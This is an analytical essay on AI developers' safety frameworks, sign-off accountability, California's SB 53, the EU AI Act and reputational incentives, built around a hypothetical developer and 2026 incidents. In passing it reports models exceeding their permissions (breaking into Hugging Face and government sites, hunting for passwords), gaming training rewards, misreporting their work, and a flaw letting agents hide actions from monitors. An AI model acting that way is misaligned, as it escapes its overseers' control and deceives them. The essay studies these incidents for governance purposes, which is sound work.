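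Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permissions and stopping it from quitting when it meets an obstacle, which the company calls laziness. If a customer asks Heron to update a database and Heron lacks the password, a lazy model stops, while an overreaching one looks for a password somewhere it has no permission to search. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so OpenAI gave up an improvement that customers would probably have liked.

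Jain's published remarks don't reveal who made the decision, which tests the model failed or what result would have been good enough. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended against release, or leadership may have decided before the group met. That makes it hard to learn much about OpenAI's approval process from this case. The same decision would be more likely to happen again if a rule written in advance had forced it than if one senior person had happened to insist.

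OpenAI had reasons besides safety to refuse. A model that exceeds its permissions and reports badly on its work is a worse product. The company had also just disclosed that its models had accessed two American government websites, and executives from OpenAI and its rivals were due to meet President Trump the next day. Releasing a model with this fault would have been hard to defend that week. A refusal would be better evidence of how the process works if the model were popular with testers, useful to customers and dangerous only in ways the public was unlikely to notice.

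One refusal is weak evidence of a good sign-off process, because even a poor process will sometimes produce one. Suppose a developer finishes ten models that it ought to hold back. An officer who catches 90 percent of such models will almost certainly refuse at least one, but an officer who catches only 20 percent still has about an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of doing so. To estimate an officer's reliability, outsiders would need to know how many models deserved a refusal and how many of those the officer approved.

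Refusing a public release also doesn't prevent harm at earlier stages. The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing. On the day of the GPT-6.1 Astra announcement, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this. If someone could refuse to continue a run because the documentation was poor, sign-off would cover a dangerous period before release.

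California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta's claim that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Bonta also alleges that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A company with that culture can still refuse to release a model, but if the allegations are true, OpenAI's officers probably find it harder to refuse than the company's written procedures suggest.

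### Does a named signatory take more care?

Even without these protections, a signature can help, because people are often more careful when their own name is on a decision. The effect depends on what happens to the signatory after a wrong approval or a wrong refusal.

Suppose blocking a harmless model does the public 10 units of harm and releasing a dangerous one does 1,000. Refusing is then better for the public whenever the model has more than about a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. If Larkfield's officer blocks a harmless model, he loses 1 unit through a smaller bonus and some angry colleagues. He loses 50 if he approves a dangerous one and people trace the decision to him.

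| What the officer faces | He refuses when the chance of danger is |
|---|---|
| People trace one bad approval in five to him | above 9% |
| People trace every bad approval to him | above 2% |
| As above, but wrongly refusing costs him only 0.1 | above 0.2% |

Putting his name on the decision moves him from the first row to the second, much closer to what the public needs. Accountability improves his judgement in this way only if people can connect a bad outcome to his decision and he also faces consequences for refusing without good reason. In the third row, he is too cautious and blocks models that the public would be better off having. At AI developers today, the pressure to launch makes the first row a more likely problem than the third.

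Power worries that people will instead protect themselves without becoming more or less willing to take risks. The officer could ask ten managers for certificates and sign because all ten are in the file. If something goes wrong, he can show that he relied on the experts. Power says auditors similarly tend to give opinions on a company's processes rather than on whether those processes work. The Nimrod's independent adviser also supported a safety case without reading the reports behind it.

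Requiring a second signature can make the first signer less careful. Suppose one officer working alone would catch 60 percent of dangerous models. Two officers who are each that careful, and whose mistakes are independent, would together catch 84 percent. But if each relies on the other's check and catches only 30 percent, together they would catch 51 percent, fewer than one officer working alone. This is a reason to give the chief executive and the safety officer different questions to answer, so that neither can leave the work to the other.

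Power wants organisations to accept that a reasonable judgement can turn out to be wrong, while still dealing with people who behave dishonestly. Under this principle, Larkfield would judge the officer on the evidence he asked for and the reasons he recorded, not only on what Heron did later, so he would have less to gain from vague wording. Power has no data on how well the principle works, and a company could abuse it by calling every bad decision reasonable.

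Personal accountability has another limit, which matters especially for catastrophic risks. If the harm from a dangerous model were 1,000,000 units instead of 1,000, the public would want the officer to refuse whenever the chance of danger was above 1 in 100,000. He would still refuse only above 2 percent, because the most he could lose would still be his career.

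## How law turns a safety framework into legal exposure

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that broke its own framework used to risk criticism and perhaps some resignations. In California it now also risks a fine, because the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

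Suppose Larkfield's framework promises that engineers will close any known way around Heron's filters within seven days, and one repair takes nine. When the framework was voluntary, Larkfield could admit the delay and move on, as Anthropic did when it finished a round of tests three days late. Under SB 53, the same delay may be a violation. Larkfield can avoid further violations by repairing the filters faster, but it can also avoid them by changing "within seven days" to "promptly", which doesn't make Heron safer.

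The choice depends on what a vaguer promise would cost. Suppose Larkfield finds 12 such flaws a year and repairs 5 percent of them late, and that every late repair comes to light and brings the maximum fine of $1 million. It can expect to pay 12 × 0.05 × $1 million, or $600,000 a year. Another engineer would cost $300,000 a year and cut the share of repairs that are late to 1 percent, so expected fines would fall to $120,000 and the total cost would be $420,000. A vaguer promise would remove these fines, so Larkfield hires the engineer only if that promise would cost it more than $420,000 a year in criticism and lost customers.

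A bigger fine can make rewording the promise more attractive. At $10 million per violation, Larkfield's costs with the extra engineer would be $1.5 million, so it would reword the promise unless the damage to its reputation cost more. Fining companies for broken promises works best when public pressure or a legal minimum stops them from promising less.

### What the laws require

SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. The framework must describe how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards, protect unreleased weights, use outside assessors and manage the risks of internal use, among other topics. But SB 53 doesn't set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be. If Larkfield wrote a weak framework and followed it exactly, it would satisfy the duty to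 comply with its own policy. The attorney general can therefore act on failures that a compliance review would find, but SB 53 contains no penalty for a framework that would fail an adequacy review.

Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about following their frameworks. A developer has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. This defence doesn't cover breaking the framework, although the fine depends on how serious the violation was. Larkfield could therefore be fined for a repair that took nine days even if it acted honestly, which gives its lawyers a reason to object to the seven-day limit.

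Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents the law lists involve actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights. The eleven-month gap in the filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms wouldn't seem to qualify unless it led to a catastrophe. One type of incident requires no injury. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

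Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include the large-scale dangers that safety frameworks cover. The duty to reduce risk comes closer to requiring an outcome than anything in SB 53, though the Act doesn't say how much risk may remain. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

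Developers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Zhu explains that signatories must maintain a safety framework, reassess it at least every 12 months, and send each update to the AI Office within five business days. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) points out that the AI Office can also demand documents and evaluate models itself. A developer that makes its framework vaguer is still subject to those powers.

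| Duty | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Publish or share a framework | Publish it, and justify material changes within 30 days | Signatories send it and each update to the AI Office |
| Follow it | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | Signatories commit to carrying it out |
| Report incidents | Usually within 15 days | Serious incidents, to the AI Office |
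| Undergo an outside audit | No, but the framework must describe any use of outside assessors | The AI Office can evaluate models |
| Reach a safety outcome | No | Assess and reduce systemic risk, with no numerical limit |

Other American states have taken up the subject, including Illinois (SB 315) and New York (the RAISE Act). The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

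California's attorney general is already in court with OpenAI. To fine a developer for violating its framework, he would have to identify a commitment and show that the company broke it. That is much easier if the company promised to act "within seven days" than if it promised to act "promptly".

### Whether companies now promise less

At least one company has weakened a commitment to the legal minimum and cited the law as its reason. Microsoft's first framework committed it to discuss improvements every six months. Its 2026 version requires this only every twelve months, and Zhu quotes the company as saying it changed the timing "to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 requires a review at least once a year. The change may not make Microsoft's models less safe, but it replaced a stricter voluntary practice with a rule intended as a minimum.

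xAI removed a number. At the end of December 2025, its criterion for deploying a system was that it lied less than half the time on a test called MASK. By June 2026 the company had replaced this with general criteria for acceptable risk. Zhu found no published account of the revision, although SB 53 requires large developers to justify any material modification. The law doesn't define "material", so it's hard to say whether xAI should have published a justification, and without one outsiders can't tell whether legal exposure had anything to do with the change.

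The overall pattern is less clear. Zhu traced six revisions that developers completed before SB 53 took effect and six completed afterwards. Among substantive changes to existing commitments, 78 percent weakened, removed or relocated a commitment in the earlier revisions, compared with 72 percent in the later ones. Developers also added 52 commitments in the earlier revisions and 121 in the later ones.

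This is weak evidence against the idea that legal exposure makes companies promise less. Meta's revision alone accounts for 57 of the later additions, and Zhu counts even a statement about what a company "may" do as a commitment. A law that lists topics for a framework will lead companies to write more sentences on those topics, and nobody knows what they would have written without it.

Weaker promises aren't always worse, either. Williams and Freund think it is better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, though they worry that other developers will use Anthropic's example as an excuse. If Larkfield has never managed a repair in seven days, changing the promise to ten days makes the framework more accurate and still gives a reviewer a deadline to check, which changing it to "promptly" would not.

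### Anthropic's two policies

On December 19, 2025, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document for its legal duties. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with SB 53. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, which it said would describe what it considers best practice, even where this goes beyond or differs from the law.

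Anthropic's voluntary policy and its compliance framework differ, for example, in how they describe protections against the theft of model weights. In version 2.2 of the voluntary policy, Anthropic planned security audits that it expected to include independent checks of its threat models, sampling to see whether controls worked, and tests by renowned outside experts. Version 3.0 dropped this passage. In the current version, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as robust as its existing ones but warns that "specifics may change". The July 2026 compliance framework, which Zhu quotes, describes security controls as "regularly tested and independently reviewed" and lists measures such as penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a company's systems.

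Violating the new commitment could bring a fine, but its wording is less precise than the old voluntary wording. "Regularly" could mean every month or every three years, and "independently" doesn't specify whether the reviewer can work for Anthropic. The old passage only stated a plan, though. Zhu first classified the audit commitment as removed and later as moved to the compliance framework, which suggests that careful readers can disagree about whether the new text replaces it. Anthropic's published account of version 3.0 did not mention the move.

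There is a good case for keeping the documents separate. SB 53 covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, a much lower threshold than the voluntary policy's. In March 2026 Anthropic also gave the compliance framework provisional risk levels for harmful manipulation, which has no threshold of its own in the voluntary policy. Anthropic wants to keep that policy focused instead of expanding it "to address every obligation we face". Separation may also let the voluntary policy be more ambitious. Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments", and it would have a strong reason to set easier goals if missing one could cost $1 million.

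Anthropic has also publicly supported legal duties. It endorsed SB 53 before the bill became law (Anthropic, 2025), and in June 2026 it argued that Congress should not override state laws without passing federal rules at least as strong as the company's own proposals. A company mainly trying to escape the law would be less likely to do this, though it is easier for a company to support a law when it can write many of the duties itself.

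Anthropic can break a promise in its voluntary policy without breaking the framework it wrote to comply with SB 53. When it published that framework, Anthropic praised the law for ensuring that developers couldn't quietly abandon transparency practices. Two months later, it openly dropped its general promise to pause from the voluntary policy. SB 53 probably wouldn't have prevented the change even if the promise had been in the compliance framework, because a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification.

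The law can still apply to the voluntary policy, though. The ban on misleading statements covers whatever a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document. If Anthropic claimed in its voluntary policy that filters protected every product when it knew they didn't, keeping two documents would be no defence. A sincere promise that the company later broke would be harder to punish, because it probably wasn't false when made. The attorney general could also argue that the voluntary policy is itself a "frontier AI framework", which the California Legislature defined broadly as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. A court would then have to decide whether a company can choose which of its documents counts as its framework.

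The two policies also change together. Zhu reproduces a list of changes to the compliance framework, which shows that Anthropic revised the framework's risk levels six days after version 3.0 of the voluntary policy took effect. In July, 16 days after version 3.4, it adjusted the threshold for automated research to match that version. This suggests that the compliance framework is tied to the company's real policy and isn't just a document for lawyers. But it also means that Anthropic can loosen a legal duty by loosening the voluntary policy first and then updating the compliance framework to match. Outsiders can't check the changes, because the three earlier versions of the compliance framework are no longer on the site that hosted them.

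These texts show that the legal risk of a promise can depend on which document it appears in, but they can't show why Anthropic kept two documents. An email in which a lawyer moved a commitment from one document to the other to avoid fines would be much better evidence of the reason, as would a request from safety staff for a shorter policy.

### How courts reward evidence of process

A framework can also help protect a company's directors. Delaware law governs the boards of Anthropic and OpenAI. Under the standard from the 1996 *Caremark* case, shareholders who sue directors for poor oversight have to show bad faith. They can do so by showing that the board made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting risks, or that it had one and knowingly ignored what it learned. If Larkfield's board received a report on Heron every three months, the minutes would be a good defence against the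 first claim, even if every report was mistaken.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit proceed against directors of a company whose contaminated ice cream had killed three people. The company argued that its managers had dealt with food safety rules and inspections, but the court held that the complaint supported an inference that the board itself had no system for monitoring food safety. An AI developer's board would be in a similar position if it left catastrophic risk entirely to managers. The ruling gives directors a reason to ask for reports, but it doesn't make them liable simply for misjudging a danger.

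Federal sentencing guidelines reward process more directly. A company convicted of a crime starts with a culpability score of 5, and an effective compliance programme can lower it by 3 points. If the base fine is $10 million and nothing else affects the score, this cuts the recommended fine from $10–20 million to $4–8 million. The programme has to be generally effective at preventing and detecting crime, but one failure doesn't prove that it was ineffective. The guidelines matter to a developer only if its conduct also breaks federal criminal law, because they don't apply to civil fines under SB 53.

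A judge still has to decide whether a programme is effective. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that courts gradually come to accept companies' compliance structures as proof that the companies obey the law. American laws against discrimination at work were vague about what employers had to do. Companies responded by creating equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers then recommended to others. Once these structures were common, judges began to treat their existence as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman and her colleagues studied more than a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges deferred to such structures more over time. Judges were most likely to defer when they had to assess something they couldn't observe directly.

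An AI model's hidden aims are even harder to observe than an employer's motives, so judges may be tempted to rely on safety frameworks in the same way. Companies invented these frameworks, and the California Legislature has already built much of SB 53 around them, noting that the major developers had made them an industry best practice. Standard forms could also encourage judges to defer. METR (2025) published a sample framework, based mainly on the EU's Code, with sections for developers to fill in. METR warns that the sample isn't necessarily its idea of an ideal framework, but a judge who sees the same headings in every company's document might take them as a sign of reasonable care.

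Edelman's evidence comes only from employment law, so it can't show that courts will treat AI developers similarly. An AI catastrophe would also attract far more attention than most employment disputes, and experts on each side would probably argue at length about whether the safeguards worked.

### A model and a hypothesis

Burnat and Davidson use a mathematical model to explain how serious harm can occur despite visible compliance. In the model, a company sells an AI system to a business customer and chooses how much to reveal and how much to spend on reducing harm. A regulator generally needs evidence to punish the company. The company reveals only the minimum that its customers require, because revealing more costs money and makes a penalty more likely. It then reduces harm until further reduction would cost more than it would save in expected penalties.

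In the worked example, the chance of harm is 60 percent if the company does nothing to reduce it. If the customer does no monitoring, the required disclosures produce usable evidence about 18 percent of the time. At the assumed costs, the company then lowers the chance of harm by only 18 points, to 42 percent. A customer who would find it very hard to switch suppliers monitors a little, which lowers the chance to 37 percent. If switching is easier, the customer monitors more and the chance falls to 27 percent. If a strong independent audit is added, it falls to zero.

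Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from real companies. Their model covers a single company and ordinary harms to customers, so it is little help in judging the size of any effect on catastrophic risk. It also treats the required level of disclosure as fixed. Under SB 53, a developer decides much of what it promises, which gives it another way to avoid penalties that the model leaves out. The strong audit in the example also depends on auditors being truly independent, which Burnat and Davidson admit they may not be.

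*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* proposes that additional AI regulation can leave an organisation with less control over its AI. The paper distinguishes visible structures, such as committees and policies, from the practical ability to change or stop a system. New rules may spread authority across so many departments that nobody can act quickly, or create committees with no power to intervene. Organisations may also depend on suppliers whose systems they don't understand.

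The paper doesn't test this hypothesis, and it mainly concerns organisations such as banks and hospitals, many of which buy AI from others. The problem with suppliers hardly applies to Anthropic or OpenAI, which train their own models, but the problem of divided authority could. Suppose Larkfield's lawyers control its compliance framework, its safety team controls the voluntary policy and its engineers run the filters. If an engineer finds a dangerous flaw on a Friday evening, all three groups may need to agree before anyone can take Heron offline. If one officer has clear authority to do it alone, the extra documents needn't cause any delay. A researcher could test the hypothesis by comparing how long companies take to withdraw faulty models before and after new legal duties begin.

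### What voluntary policies lacked

Supporters of these laws can reply that even a vague framework now comes with duties that a voluntary policy never had. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and state how far outside evaluators were involved. If it redacts a required document, it must explain why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions. Developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use, so the agency may learn about a dangerous model that the company never sells.

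SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for warning the attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. If an employee sues and shows that a warning contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Larkfield's biologist would have this protection, but a salesperson who noticed the same danger would have to rely on California's more general whistleblower law.

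Much of this scrutiny is not public, because incident reports, summaries of internal risk and whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the public will get anonymised annual summaries. SB 53 also gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to block a model's deployment, so a company could proceed even if its risk summary was alarming.

Directors will find it harder to ignore a warning. Large developers must let these employees report dangers anonymously and must share the reports at least once a quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. If Larkfield's biologist warns that Heron's filters don't work and the board does nothing, its minutes could become evidence that it knew. Under Delaware law, the record that would otherwise protect the directors could then help shareholders sue them.

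## When fear of blame reduces the real danger

A director who has a faulty filter repaired because she fears a lawsuit still makes the model safer. Supporters of safety frameworks can argue more generally that AI companies value their reputations, which a catastrophe or proof of negligence would ruin, so they have to be safe to protect them. If this is right, a company's fear for itself also protects the public.

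### From reputation to safety

AI developers do have a lot to lose if people stop trusting them. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that uncertainty about risk is a major barrier to businesses adopting AI, and that suppliers have offered unlimited indemnities (promises to cover customers' losses) to keep up their sales. They value an investment as its expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty:

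value = *E*(*X*) − *λ* × *σ*(*X*)

Here *E*(*X*) is the expected return, *σ*(*X*) is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the return could vary, and *λ* is how much the investor dislikes that variation. Suppose Larkfield expects Heron to earn $100 million, with a standard deviation of $40 million. A stronger filter would lower the expected return to $95 million and the standard deviation to $20 million. If *λ* is 0.5, Heron is worth $80 million without the filter and $85 million with it, so Larkfield installs the filter. Tomei and colleagues think *λ* is low when people are excited about AI. If it falls to 0.2, Heron is worth $92 million without the filter and $91 million with it, so Larkfield leaves the filter out. Tomei and colleagues don't claim that markets alone can protect society.

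A catastrophe traced to a developer's model would probably ruin the developer, but lesser failures may do it surprisingly little damage. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, 2026, and began releasing a stronger model about six weeks later. Press attention also doesn't always match the danger. The Next Web complained that most coverage of Anthropic's August Risk Report led with the new rating for misaligned models rather than the gap in the biological filters, which it considered more serious. If The Next Web was right, a company guided by the headlines would have focused on the less serious problem.

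The last step in the defence is the weakest, because a company can often protect its reputation without making anything safer. Suppose closing a gap in Heron's filters costs $2 million, while a reassuring report costs $500,000. If the gap stays open, there is a 10 percent chance that journalists will find it, which would cost Larkfield $30 million. Relying on the report costs $3.5 million on average, including the report itself, so Larkfield closes the gap. If the chance of discovery is only 3 percent, relying on the report costs $1.4 million, and Larkfield leaves the gap open.

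Power partly conceded this defence when he accepted that the two risks may be identical for an organisation that depends mainly on its reputation. AI developers fit this description fairly well. But losing its reputation can be a company's greatest business risk even when the loss is out of proportion to the harm the company does to others, as Shell found with the Brent Spar.

Power also replied that individuals inside such an organisation still face personal consequences if they are blamed. Suppose a manager at Larkfield finds a flaw with a 1 percent chance of costing the company $10 billion. The expected loss is $100 million, and fixing the flaw would delay the launch at a cost of $20 million, so Larkfield would want to know. The manager, however, would lose a $50,000 bonus if the launch were late. If she keeps quiet, she has a 1 percent chance of losing a job worth $500,000 to her, which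 is an expected loss of only $5,000. Staff can therefore have an incentive to hide risks that the company would want to fix.

### What a public goal did at Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky provides the best evidence from AI that fear of embarrassment can make a model safer. He believes Anthropic's models would be less resistant to jailbreaks, for the uses its strongest filters target, without something very like its Responsible Scaling Policy. Researchers prioritized those filters largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks.

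Once the classifiers had been invented, other teams had to build them into Anthropic's products, keep them cheap and fast, update them, and deal with customers whose harmless questions they blocked. Somebody had to decide which customers to exempt, and the companies that sell Claude on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers. Many of the people involved were busy and disagreed about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without a public goal, only some teams would have prioritized the work, and the classifiers would have been weak as a result. The policy gave all the teams the same goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer could follow the decisions that affected that goal.

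The claim can't be tested against a version of Anthropic without a policy, so it depends on Karnofsky's judgement of what his colleagues would otherwise have done. He is also unsure whether resisting these particular jailbreaks was worth all the effort. The eleven-month gap on the contractor platforms shows that, even with a shared goal, nobody checked every place where the filters were supposed to run.

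Karnofsky's verdict on security is more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to expand its security work and concentrate on preventing the theft of model weights, especially by limiting how fast data can leave its systems. If the weights filled 2 terabytes and the limit were 100 gigabytes a day, for instance, a thief would need 20 days to copy them. Karnofsky thinks the expansion was good and the limit a reasonable bet, but he worries that Anthropic neglected what he calls the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect against all sorts of attack.

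Anthropic's failures that summer give his worry some support, because they involved a partner's badly configured test environment rather than stolen weights. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that a large security effort in the spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Still, nobody can show that less work on protecting weights would have led to more checks on partners.

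The higher security goals did even less good, because nobody knew how to reach them. Karnofsky says the urgency disappeared, and staff could either gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements and hope the requirements didn't apply soon. These goals also created pressure not to declare a threshold crossed. He concludes that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable and would clearly do good. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which replaced the old requirements as the main source of pressure to make progress, sets goals that many departments must work on together.

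Karnofsky doesn't think embarrassment alone is enough. He expects a policy to have little or no effect at a company that adopted it just to look good, because most of the benefit comes from employees who take it seriously. Outside pressure may lead an indifferent company to hire such people, but only if critics look at the company's actions as well as the text of its policy.

### The pauses of 2026

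OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work between July and September 2026. Stopping dangerous work before outsiders know about a problem is better evidence of concern for safety than stopping afterwards. The table also includes two earlier decisions that Anthropic revealed only in August.

| Problem | When the company noticed | When the public learned | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
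| OpenAI: break-in at Hugging Face | Early signs in late May and on June 27; its own responsibility on July 20 | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI | Paused many research runs straight afterwards, and some training for two weeks |
| OpenAI: Astra's hacking ability | August 6 | August 7 | Slowed Astra's development; restarted a large training run on August 28 |
| OpenAI: research model reached the internet | September, probably the 20th | Pause reported by September 27 | Paused work on its most capable models until October 1 |
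| Anthropic: three break-ins during tests | July 23–24 | July 30 | Stopped cyber evaluations on July 23; paused riskier training for several weeks |
| Anthropic: models gaming their training | February, and again in spring | August 31 | Undid three days of training in February; froze changes to training environments for about a month in April |

OpenAI's first pause came after outsiders knew something was wrong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in May an internal team saw agents (models working on their own) using the internet without permission, and that in June a monitoring tool raised an alert but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised it had caused the Hugging Face breach only when it asked Hugging Face for help and the two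 companies compared notes. OpenAI (2026) made this public the next day.

The warnings in May and June are some evidence that private concern was not enough to stop dangerous work at OpenAI. But the staff may have misjudged how serious the signs were, in which case neither concern for safety nor fear of exposure would have made them act. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some of the signs could have led to an earlier response.

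In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced the two-week pause, OpenAI cited both the break-in and Astra's possible hacking ability as reasons for strengthening safeguards. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). But the company had paused some work immediately after the break-in, and it gave no start date for the two weeks, so outsiders can't tell exactly where the pause falls in relation to the two discoveries.

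A pause after a public scandal is weak evidence of a company's motive. Suppose a company that cares about safety would pause 95 percent of the time after such a scandal, and a company that fears only exposure would pause 90 percent of the time. The first company is then only about 1.06 times as likely to pause as the second. If the same companies would pause 50 and 10 percent of the time over a problem that no outsider knew about, the first would be five times as likely to pause, so a secret pause would be much stronger evidence that a company cares about safety.

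The Astra decision comes closer to the second kind of case, because OpenAI's own tests raised the alarm. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company concluded one night that it couldn't rule out critical abilities and published this the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow development, as its framework required, and that it had voluntarily told the White House about the delay. Nobody outside had caught Astra doing anything wrong. But OpenAI had admitted its role in the break-in less than three weeks earlier, so it could expect people to examine its next model closely, and it immediately got credit for caution.

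Reports disagree about when OpenAI paused training in September. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) puts the decision hours after OpenAI disclosed, on September 25, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. That would put the start around September 20, before the disclosure, and make concern for safety a somewhat more likely motive than fear of blame. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident that led to the pause to September 2, which may be an error for September 20. If September 2 is right, OpenAI took more than two weeks to pause.

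Anthropic made its July decisions after a scandal at OpenAI, and searched its own records only after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company stopped all cyber evaluations on the day the search began, and within a week told the affected organisations it could reach. Greg Casar (2026), a member of Congress, pointed out in a letter to the company that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months. He saw nothing to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it.

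Anthropic may have learned from OpenAI's news that such a failure was possible, or the news may have led it to expect awkward questions. The two organisations it had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the intrusions, so Anthropic could perhaps have kept the intrusions quiet, and it deserves credit for publishing them. But it also used the announcement to contrast itself with OpenAI, describing its own case as closer to an operational failure than to a misaligned model. A month later it listed two problems with the models' behaviour alongside the security failure, and in a later assessment it admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The first account was the most flattering, though early accounts are often incomplete, and Anthropic did publish the corrections.

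Anthropic's February and April decisions are the best evidence that a developer will slow down when outsiders aren't watching. In February it undid three days of training after a model learned to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it froze changes to its training environments and flagged more than 10 percent of those in use, which it reinstated only after fixing them. No scandal prompted these decisions, and Anthropic apparently didn't announce them at the time. But it had a commercial reason to act, since customers don't want a model that cheats. The public also has only Anthropic's own account of the decisions, which it gave while defending itself over the July incidents.

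The order of events therefore doesn't show whether the pauses from July to September came from concern for safety or concern about exposure. Both motives lead to the same decision when outsiders are watching. The motive matters less for judging what the pauses achieved than for predicting what these companies will do once outsiders stop watching.

The pauses seem to have reduced some dangers. OpenAI had its own agents attack its research environments, then fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Anthropic built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test before the action runs. Each company reported its own results. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI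 told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

### When the harm exceeds what a company can lose

A developer can survive the loss of money, customers and trust that follows a break-in, but a catastrophe may do far more harm than the whole company is worth. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell explained why people and firms take too little care when they cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. They can lose no more than their assets, however great the harm. Shavell wrote about legal liability, but reputational losses are limited in the same way, since a company's owners can't lose more than the company is worth.

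Suppose Larkfield can lose at most $100 billion and is considering three safeguards that cost $0.3 billion each. These figures are invented.

| Danger | Harm to society | Loss to Larkfield | Cut in probability | Value to society | Value to Larkfield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious accident | 50 | 50 | 1 percentage point | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Catastrophe | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 percentage points | 1.0 | 0.1 |
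| Embarrassing incident | 1 | 20 | 2 percentage points | 0.02 | 0.4 |

Fear for its reputation leads Larkfield to buy the first and third safeguards but not the second. The first guards against ordinary accidents and is worth more than it costs, both to the company and to society. The second guards against catastrophes and is worth twice as much to society as the first. The third guards against embarrassment and does very little to protect the public.

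Even the first safeguard's value to Larkfield depends on people tracing the accident to the company. If there is only a 50 percent chance that they do, perhaps because the attacker used several companies' models, the safeguard is worth 0.25 to Larkfield, which is less than it costs.

The limit on losses also removes the reason to make a catastrophe less severe. Suppose Larkfield could build an emergency system that would reduce the harm from 1,000 to 300 without making the catastrophe less likely. Larkfield would lose 100 either way, so it would gain nothing from the system. If the harm is as severe as the existential threats in Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk, nobody may be left to blame Larkfield.

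A defender of reputation as an incentive can reply that one safeguard often works against several dangers. If the same filter prevented both the accident and the catastrophe in the table, it would be worth 0.6 to Larkfield, and the company would buy it. The work OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026 to isolate their test environments is plausibly an example, because it protects against embarrassing break-ins and might also help contain a more dangerous model. This argument doesn't apply to precautions that matter only in the worst cases, though some employees would pay for those out of conscience, which the table leaves out.

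### Evidence from polluting industries

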